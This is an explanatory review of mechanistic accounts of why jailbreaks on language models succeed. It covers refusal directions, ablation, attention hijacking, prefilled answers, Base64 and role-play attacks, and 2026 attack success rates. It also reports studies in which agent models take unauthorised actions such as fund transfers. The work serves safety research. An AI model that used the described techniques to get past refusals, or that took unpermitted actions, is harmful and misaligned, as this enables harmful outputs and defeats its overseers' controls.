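# Why jailbreak attacks on language models succeed: the mechanistic explanations and the evidence for them

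## How chat models refuse, and the rival explanations of jailbreaks

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for malware. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a chat model to give a harmful answer it would refuse to give if asked plainly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) use the word in nearly this sense in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Researchers rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when the jailbreak is used.

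Much of the research on jailbreaks builds attacks or defences without examining the model's internals. A smaller body of research uses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. Researchers in this field look for the cause of a jailbreak in the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply. This requires access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), so they mostly study models with published weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

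Commercial products usually have protection outside the model as well. Some companies add a separate guardrail model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, or rewrites unsafe replies (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*). One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which examine both prompts and responses (Kumari, *Explained*, news article, November 2026). An attack on a product has to get past these filters too. The explanations below cover only why the model's own refusal training sometimes fails.

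### From prompt to reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector starts the token's residual stream. The model, a transformer, is a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer deletes it.

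Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x is the vector of one token at the start of a layer, then, leaving out some details such as normalisation, the layer computes

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that carries information from one token to another. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. To decide how much to copy from where, a head computes a score s(n, i) for the current token n and each token i up to and including n. The score is the dot product of a "query" vector made from token n and a "key" vector made from token i, divided by the square root of the key's length in numbers. The head then turns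 the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight(n, i) = exp(s(n, i)) / (sum over all j of exp(s(n, j)))

These weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one part of the prompt must give less to the rest. Heads attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so text before a request can change the vectors at the request's tokens, but text after it cannot.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

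Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn starts. The template tokens between the request and the reply are the answer-start tokens, which many papers call post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every prompt and mean nothing by themselves, but their vectors take in information from everything before them, and the model uses the last one's vector to produce the first token of the reply. If refusal is determined before the model starts to write, the evidence should be visible at these tokens, so many studies measure there.

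Chat models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, which gives it a strong tendency to continue the text it is given. They then fine-tune it on conversations and preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare replies and the training favours the kind they prefer. Other methods use feedback from an AI or train on the preference data directly. The fine-tuned model opens its replies to harmful requests with stock phrases, such as an apology or a statement that it can't help. Programmers don't write a refusal rule, and refusal has to arise in the same layers that handle grammar and facts.

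Because refusals tend to use stock phrases, many studies count them by searching replies for those phrases. But a reply without a refusal phrase is weak evidence that an attack succeeded, since it may be nonsense or off topic. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate model that judges whether the reply is harmful.

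### The families of attack

Attackers change prompts in many ways, and researchers sort the results into rough families.

- Optimised suffixes are strings, often unintelligible, that a search algorithm appends to the request and adjusts until the model tends to comply; *Snare* (2026) traces the family to an algorithm called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient).
- Role-play attacks place the request inside a fictional scenario and assign the model a persona.
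- Persuasion attacks reword the request with the techniques people use to talk one another round.
- Encoding and translation attacks put the request into a code, an unusual spelling or another language.
- Prefilled answers supply the opening words of the model's own reply, so that the model has to carry on from them.
- Forced formats require the reply to take a set form, such as a data structure or a particular style.
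- Many-turn attacks start with harmless questions and approach the harmful one gradually over several exchanges.
- Long-reasoning attacks target models that write out their reasoning before answering, and make them work through a long stretch of harmless reasoning first.

Some of these attacks keep the harmful request word for word and add text around it. A suffix comes after the request, and a role-play wrapper usually surrounds it. Encoding and persuasion change the request itself. A prefilled answer leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies the start of the model's reply. It would be a little surprising if such different changes all worked in the same way, although they might still produce the same internal change before the reply begins.

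### Directions, steering and directional ablation

Most of the studies rest on an idea with the name linear representation hypothesis: a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its residual-stream vectors, so that how far a vector extends along the direction tells how strongly the concept is present. The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts the averages:

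r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If the two sets differ in topic, length or anything else besides harm, the computed difference will reflect that too. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) deal with this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* by writing, for each harmful request, a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output.

Dividing r by its length gives u, a vector of length one in the same direction. The projection of a vector x onto u is the dot product x · u, a single number. Some papers report cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of x and so compares only the directions of the two vectors.

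Activation steering adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

x' = x + a r

A positive a pushes the vector towards the harmful average and a negative a pushes it away. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a 2023 paper, builds the steering vector from as little as one pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. If a is too small, nothing changes. If it is too large, the model enters states that no ordinary text would produce, and its output can turn to nonsense.

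Directional ablation removes whatever a vector has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

x' = x − (x · u) u

Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, so that no layer can write the direction back into the stream.

Ablation sets every prompt to the same value along the direction, while steering moves every prompt by the same amount, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the average for harmful requests is (5, 2) and the average for harmless ones is (1, 2). Then r = (4, 0), which has length 4, and u = (1, 0). Take a prompt with the vector x = (3, 4). Its projection onto u is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Steering gives (7, 4) with a = 1 and (−1, 4) with a = −1. Neither edit changes the second coordinate, which stands for everything else the vector encodes. Ablation also sends a prompt at (5, 4) to (0, 4), while steering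 with a = −1 sends it to (1, 4).

The example also contains a trap that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out. The average harmless request has the value 1 along the direction, so an ablated vector, at 0, is lower than that of a typical harmless request. Zero has no special meaning here. Their correction ablates to a reference point instead. If m is the mean of the harmless requests,

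x' = x − (x · u) u + (m · u) u

which takes the prompt at (3, 4) to (1, 4). They then add a r to set the strength of the behaviour from that known baseline.

The same subtraction can produce quite different directions, depending on which token and which prompts go into it, and much of the dispute about jailbreaks concerns two of them. A refusal direction is one along which refused and answered requests differ, and editing it changes refusal. A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary test sets, because a well-trained model refuses the harmful requests and answers the others. The model's mistakes, where it answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, help distinguish them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use these mistakes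 to compare the vector at the last token of the request with the vector at the last answer-start token. They take their harmfulness direction from the request token and their refusal direction from the answer-start token.

A study's findings can therefore depend on which tokens it measures. Ball and colleagues first took their harmfulness vector from the token that closes the user's turn. Because other work had linked that token to the decision to refuse, they built a second version by averaging over all the tokens of the prompt.

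### Probes, features, ablated parts and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the request is harmful. If it succeeds, the information is in the vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the information. A probe with enough capacity may also memorise its training data. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

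A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a residual-stream vector into a few active features out of a large stock. It computes

f = φ(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where φ is a non-linear function, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and, at the same time, keeps most entries of f at zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_d, and people give it a label by looking at the text that activates it. The researcher does not have to choose a concept in advance, as with a difference in means, but the labels are interpretations and may be wrong. Jailbreaks bring a further difficulty, since the feature that matters may be one that the attack has switched off. Methods that start from the features active on a prompt will miss it, according to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026).

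Component ablation disables a part of the model, such as one attention head, and measures the effect. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which disturbs the model less. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use zero ablation to sort heads by function. They count a head as supporting safety if zeroing it raises the attack success rate, and as supporting continuation of the harmful text if zeroing it lowers the rate. They also amplify heads by multiplying their output by a factor above one. A related method, attention knockout, leaves the heads running but sets the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, so that one stretch of text cannot pass information to another.

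Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the value at one layer and token with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that value was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

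For jailbreaks, the natural pair of runs to patch between is a plain request, which the model refuses, and the same request inside an attack, which it answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching answer different questions. Copying values from the refused run into the jailbroken run finds what is sufficient to restore refusal, while copying in the other direction finds what is necessary for it. Suppose refusal needed two signals, one that the request is harmful and one that it is meant seriously, and an attack removed both. Restoring either signal alone would not restore refusal, but removing either from the refused run would end it. If either signal were enough for refusal, the pattern would reverse, so that restoring one would restore refusal and removing only one would change nothing. A null result from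 patching in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a part is irrelevant. Successfully patching a late layer shows that the information has reached that layer, but it is little evidence of where the model computed it, because the layer's value already includes the work of all earlier layers.

Patching between prompts of different lengths is difficult because their tokens have no obvious match. The answer-start tokens are identical in both prompts, so patching there is easy. Kumar and Ahuja also patch at the request itself, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak. Path patching is a finer variant that lets a changed value reach only one later component, which helps separate a direct effect from one that passes through other components.

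Any of these edits can serve as a repair, meaning a change inside the model that brings back refusal on a prompt that would otherwise succeed as a jailbreak. Chowdhury and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They compute the harmful-minus-benign difference at the answer-start tokens for plain prompts and again for prompts inside a role-play wrapper, then subtract the wrapped difference from the plain one. Their repair adds the result to the answer-start tokens of the wrapped harmful prompts, which restores the part of the difference that the wrapper removed.

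### Six explanations

Harmfulness suppression is the view that a jailbreak makes the model represent the request as less harmful. The model then doesn't refuse because nothing triggers a refusal, much as with a harmless question. Ball and colleagues propose this as a possible common mechanism behind different attacks. It seems a natural guess for encoded requests, which the model may understand well enough to answer without linking them to the harmful requests in its safety training.

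In the refusal suppression explanation, the failure happens one step later. The model still represents the harm, but the refusal signal does not form, or is too weak to matter. Zhao and colleagues explain certain jailbreaks this way. Chowdhury and colleagues ask whether role-play weakens what they call the "safety relay", the link through which the model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests influences whether it refuses.

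Attention hijacking is a claim about the route. Heads that should carry information from the harmful request to the answer-start tokens attend to other text instead. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, develop it for optimised suffixes, which in their account come to dominate what the answer-start tokens take in. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, extend a related idea to several kinds of attack. For each head they add up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the tokens of the harmful request:

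P = sum of weight(n, i) over all tokens i in the request

They then divide the value of P under attack by its value for the request alone. A ratio below one means that attention has moved away from the request. Because the weights sum to one, any added text, even harmless text, is likely to lower the ratio somewhat, so the useful comparison is with harmless additions of the same length. The fix that follows from their account is to sharpen attention by dividing the scores by a number below one before the softmax, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens.

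According to the competing-computation explanation, jailbreaks succeed when refusal loses to something else the model has learned to do, such as continuing a text, keeping up a persona or following a format. Deng and colleagues describe a conflict between the two stages of training, in which next-token prediction rewards continuing the text and safety training rewards breaking off. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, similarly attributes the success of prefilled answers to the ordinary effect of earlier text on later text, not to an attack on the safety mechanism in particular. The related competing-objectives hypothesis of Wei and colleagues is older and more general. It concerns the goals of training and makes no claim about specific components.

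The idea of a shared jailbreak direction also comes from Ball and colleagues. They form a jailbreak vector for each type of attack by taking a difference in means between prompts with the attack and the same requests without it:

v = mean(request with the attack) − mean(same request without it)

If the vectors for dissimilar attacks point in similar directions, and subtracting one attack's vector stops the others, then the attacks may shift the model's internal state in the same way, as adding a single steering vector would.

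Kumar and Ahuja doubt that a single explanation covers all jailbreaks. They argue that different attacks may strengthen or suppress different internal concepts, and that an attack that works on requests about violence may fail on requests about cyberattacks. They instead look for local explanations, which explain why a particular prompt worked by finding the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse it. *HARC* (2026) supports a coarser version of this view, in which the signal an attack suppresses depends on the kind of attack.

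### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about a successful jailbreak. In the table, the harm signal is the projection onto a harmfulness direction at the request, and the refusal signal is the projection onto a refusal direction at the answer-start tokens.

| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Attention | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
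| Harmfulness suppression | Falls towards the level of harmless requests | Falls as a consequence | No prediction | Raising the harm signal again |
| Refusal suppression | Stays high | Weak or absent | No prediction | Restoring the refusal signal; raising the harm signal further should do much less |
| Attention hijacking | Stays high at the request's own tokens | Weak, because little information arrives from the request | Moves from the request to the added text | Turning attention back to the request, or blocking the added text |
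| Competing computation | Stays high | May form normally and still lose | No shift needed | Weakening the competing components or amplifying those that support refusal |
| Shared jailbreak direction | Changes in the same way under every attack | Changes in the same way under every attack | No prediction | Subtracting the vector of one attack, which should stop the others too |
| Causes differ by prompt | Falls for some prompts only | Falls for some prompts only | Moves for some prompts only | A different repair for different prompts |

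Harmfulness suppression and refusal suppression are rival explanations of why a given jailbreak prompt works. Both imply a weak refusal signal, but only refusal suppression implies that the harm signal survives. If an attack weakens the harm signal only partly, for example by a third, deciding between them requires restoring that signal alone and checking whether the model refuses again. Both explanations can be right for different attacks, such as harmfulness suppression for encoded requests and refusal suppression for role-play.

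The shared direction and the view that causes differ are also rival explanations, because they differ on whether one mechanism accounts for many attacks. A vector that pushes the model towards refusal in general will stop many attacks, whatever made each of them succeed, just as a strong enough push can make the model refuse harmless requests. So a repair that transfers from one attack to another is good evidence of a common remedy but weaker evidence of a common cause. Testing the same repair on matched benign requests helps separate the two. If the model starts refusing those too, the repair has overridden the decision rather than restored what the attack removed. A shared direction could also be just the harmfulness or refusal direction with its sign reversed, in which case it would summarize one of the other explanations.

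Attention hijacking fits well with refusal suppression and may cause it. If the answer-start tokens take in little from the request, no refusal signal can form there, even though the request's own tokens still encode the harm. A researcher who measured the harm signal only at the answer-start tokens would find it weak and might report harmfulness suppression.

Competing computation is the hardest of the six explanations to define precisely. It differs clearly from refusal suppression only when the refusal signal forms at about its usual strength and the model complies anyway. If the components that favour continuation also weaken the refusal signal on its way to the output, the two explanations describe the same event, with competing computation as the cause and refusal suppression as the result.

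## Evidence from prompts and answers

Researchers who cannot see a model's weights can still test explanations of jailbreaks by changing one part of a prompt and counting how often the model refuses. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Jailbroken* with the leading commercial models of the time. They proposed two reasons why safety training fails and built attacks to test each.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

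Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing conflicts with the first two. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore follow instructions written in a form, such as a code, in which it never learned to refuse.

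Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 through the chat interface. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing. Requests of this kind had informed the models' safety training. The researchers also used 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer. They did not look at these 317 until they had collected their data.

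Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives by telling the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful opening. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless. Ordinary text rarely continues such an opening with a refusal, so next-token prediction then favours an answer. When the researchers replaced the opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. (They call this type of prompt "refusal suppression", which is also the name of a separate explanation.) When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, they got no harmful answer to any request in the set. The reversed prompt has about the same length and layout as the original, so the content of the rules must matter.

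To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into plain characters. Large models learn Base64 in pretraining, but safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, but doing both worked best by far. They take the benefit of an encoded reply as a sign that refusal depends partly on what the model has already written, a dependence that the attack with the cheerful opening also exploits. The Base64 attack, their clearest example of mismatched generalisation, therefore seems to have a second cause.

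Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' own testing. The models are long out of date, but the ideas are still used. The results show that both principles are useful for designing attacks, but are weaker evidence of why the attacks work, because an attack can succeed for a reason its designer did not have in mind.

A jailbreak's success can fit more than one explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses harmful requests disguised as educational questions to illustrate competing objectives, in which helpfulness outweighs harmlessness. But the disguise also changes what the request appears to be, so the model may simply represent it as less harmful. That would be harmfulness suppression, which involves no conflict between objectives. *Generalization Limits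 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually. Combining them takes the prompt further from the safety training data, but it may also increase the pressure to comply, so the success of a combination fits both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

Neither principle exactly matches any of the six explanations. Competing objectives is close to competing computation. Mismatched generalisation is compatible with both harmfulness suppression and refusal suppression.

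### The first tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a more specific account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply. To measure this, they took harmful answers and compared the predictions of a chat model with those of its base model, the version before fine-tuning, at each token of the answer. For position k, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

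D_k = sum over all tokens t of p_chat(t) × log(p_chat(t) / p_base(t))

where both probabilities depend on the request and on the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D_k is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after them. The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which they started a base model's reply with a refusal phrase. The base model then usually went on to refuse, although it had no refusal training. A model can therefore look safe on ordinary tests if training has changed little more than how it opens its replies.

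If this is right, prefilled answers should work. The attacker supplies the tokens at which the chat model differs most from its base model, and the model then continues from a point where the two behave much alike. One fixed opening should work for many requests, because the explanation doesn't depend on their topic. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research nonprofit FAR.AI report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that this Chinese model answered 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% when they prefilled the same short opening each time.

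The same account covers Wei and colleagues' cheerful opening, which the model writes because the prompt tells it to. It explains less about persuasion or encoded requests, where the model chooses its own first token and still doesn't refuse.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Current models still fail under attack, though some fail far more than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models had good ratings on a standard safety benchmark, and that every model tested did worse once the testers used jailbreaks. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, give a more detailed picture. For the networking company Cisco, they analysed 15 closed models from five developers, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations of several turns, where the attacker could adapt to each reply. Some of their attack success rates, in per cent,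 were:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

Most of the models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts, but all three of Amazon's Nova models were less vulnerable. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, at 7.9%. A model's resistance to a single prompt therefore does not reliably predict its resistance in a conversation, and whatever protects it in one setting may be partly absent in the other. On average, the kind of multi-turn attack mattered less than the model. Average success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points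 apart within each kind.

Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about half. The comparison is useful because the model and the tests stayed the same. One explanation is that a reasoning model processes the request again before it answers, so a refusal that doesn't form at the first token has more chances to form later. That would fit the account of Qi and colleagues, but the extra text could also help the model recognize the harm or bring its attention back to the request. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative and do not claim to have found causes. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that products add, and chose many of their prompts because they were hard to resist, so the rates do not estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use.

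Newer models also differ widely in how easily they can be jailbroken. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the same search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal here means that the jailbreak works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt, in one turn or several, breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

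*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public tests with a new test of common attack techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers.

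A low attack success rate on a closed model may be partly due to the filters around it, so results for open-weight models are a better guide to what refusal training achieves.

### How researchers judge success

All these rates depend on what counts as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate or useful. Most later studies use automated judges, since people cannot read every reply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six such judges with human labels.

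The judges apply different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar accepts an incomplete or fictional answer if it is relevant and makes some progress towards the request. StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. HarmBench is a classifier trained to recognise whether a reply shows a given harmful behaviour. The other five need a general language model as the judge, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences would come from the methods.

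Mu used two sets of replies. The first contains 400 replies from four models under five attacks, each labelled by three people. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.823 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The second contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes refusals, which leaves harder cases, and people judged only 73 of the replies successful.

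| Judge | Accuracy on 400 replies | Accuracy on 330 harder replies |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | not among the top three | 85.5% |

JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, is 85.5% accurate, but a judge that marked all 330 replies as failures would be right 78% of the time. People agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that JailbreakBench marked. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 replies as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel, its overall success rate is 26%, close to the 22% that people found.

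These errors matter more in research on mechanisms, where many studies divide prompts into successful and failed jailbreaks and compare the model's internal states between the two groups. If a third of the "successful" jailbreaks are failures, the comparison may find a difference that has little to do with jailbreaking, such as the difference between a refusal and an evasive reply. The problem is worse in studies that judge success only by counting refusal phrases.

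JADES did best on both sets, but its developers created the set of 400 replies, and the developers of JailMeter, another of the judges, created the other. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both. The test covers only English.

### Compliance when the risk is in plain view

A reasoning model's written reasoning provides slightly more evidence than its answer does. "Knowing-but-doing" (ACL Findings 2026) reports that role-playing models comply with harmful requests even though their reasoning notes the risk. This counts against harmfulness suppression for those prompts, at least in its complete form, because the model still registers the harm. It doesn't show whether the refusal signal failed to form or formed but was overridden by the persona. Models can also mention risks routinely, with little effect on what they write next, so written reasoning doesn't measure how strongly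 a model represents the harm.

*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested how a warning from outside affects eight open-weight models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The study used 192 tasks in two matched versions. In one, the agent has a chance to take an unauthorised action, such as a transfer of funds, and in the other the corresponding action is permitted. The researchers froze each task at two points before the critical action and continued it twice from the same state, once with a neutral reminder to review the remaining task and once with a reminder that also told the agent to assess safety and permissions. They did this both with a jailbreak prompt in the agent's history and with a harmless text in its place.

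The study counted three outcomes. In a rescue, the agent completes the legitimate task only when it gets the safety message. In a persistent unsafe case, it takes the unauthorised action with or without the message. In a collateral loss, the message stops it from completing a permitted task.

| Model | Rescue | Persistent unsafe | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 85.7% | 1.9% |
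| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.3% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.1% |

The same message had very different effects in different models, and a warning did not reliably undo the unsafe behaviour. However, the rates pool runs with the jailbreak and runs with harmless text, so they do not show that the jailbreak caused that behaviour. Qwen3-14B was persistently unsafe in 651 of about 760 pairs of runs. At most 384 of the 760 pairs contained the jailbreak, so at least 267 of the unsafe pairs did not. A large part of this model's unsafe behaviour seems to come from a general tendency to take unauthorised actions.

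Wang and colleagues also used activation patching. They copied the last token's vector from the run with the safety message into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's next-token scores. The effect was close to zero until the last few layers, and in seven of the eight models it peaked in the final layer. They acknowledge that edits near the output tend to have large effects anyway, but report that patching these layers also changed the agent's choice of tool more often than their control edits did. The late vector therefore carries the agent's choice, although the model may have computed that choice in earlier layers.

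### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

A jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether this is more likely when the two models represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

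To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the vector at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 others whose vectors were closest. Each list defines links between prompts, and the similarity of two models with sets of links G and G' is

m = |G ∩ G'| / |G ∪ G'|

which is the number of links the models have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they would have 50 links in common out of 150 per prompt, and m would be 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it works for models with vectors of different lengths. Because the prompts are harmless, it should also not depend on refusal.

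Angell and colleagues applied each of 33 existing jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to every prompt, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score, and counted it as a success on another model if at least one of the ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a study that samples only one reply per prompt will label many prompts more or less by chance.

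They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 means no predictive power. No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

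This correlation may partly reflect model family, since models from one family have similar vectors and probably also had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) to imitate the other's (the teacher's) replies to harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals, to preserve its safety training, but none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. In the largest pair, m rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold. The same was true of suffixes optimised on the student.

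Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in representations that models share, and that the failure of safety training to generalise cannot fully explain them. The training experiment is much better evidence for this than the correlation, because the student learned nothing about how the teacher handles harmful requests. But besides making the representations more similar, imitation may have taught the student the teacher's habits in following instructions, which could be why the same prompts work on both. Three pairs, each with a single training run, are too few to distinguish these explanations. The transfer scores also pool all 33 strategies, so they do not show whether role-play, for example, transfers better than encoded requests.

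### What behaviour can rule out

Later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier tokens. A prefilled answer comes after both the request and the answer-start tokens, so the vectors at those tokens are identical to those when the model refuses the plain request. A prefilled answer therefore cannot work by suppressing the harmfulness signal at the request or removing the refusal signal at the answer-start tokens. The cause must lie at the prefilled tokens or later, where the model may favour continuing the text or take in too little information from the request.

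When an attack only adds a suffix, the request's own tokens also keep their vectors, so the harm signal at those tokens can't fall. The suffix can still change everything the model computes at the answer-start tokens, because they come after it. Harmfulness suppression could therefore explain suffix attacks only in a modified form, in which later tokens don't receive the harm signal encoded at the earlier ones. This limit doesn't apply to role-play wrappers that start before the request, or to encoded or reworded requests.

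Wei and colleagues' controls rule out the simplest form of attention hijacking, in which any added text works by drawing attention away from the request. Their reversed rules added about as much text as the original ones but produced no harmful answers. The controls do not rule out a version in which particular words draw attention away.

When an attack changes the request itself, behaviour cannot distinguish harmfulness suppression from refusal suppression, because both lead to the same answer. Asking the model whether the encoded request is harmful does not settle the question, because asking is a new prompt, and a model that judges the request correctly when asked may not make that judgement when it is simply answering. Refusal suppression and competing computation are equally hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. The transfer of attacks between models also does not settle whether the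 attacks share a single direction, because the same prompts would work on two similar models whether the models had one weakness in common or several unrelated ones.

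## Evidence from reading internal states

When an attack rewords the request, researchers cannot tell from the model's replies whether the attack suppressed the model's harm signal or its refusal signal. They can tell, at least in principle, by reading the vectors inside the model. Several groups have measured these signals in open-weight models, and their results conflict.

### An early disagreement

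Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for a representation of harm in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public dataset, with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They subtracted the model's internal vectors within each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy.

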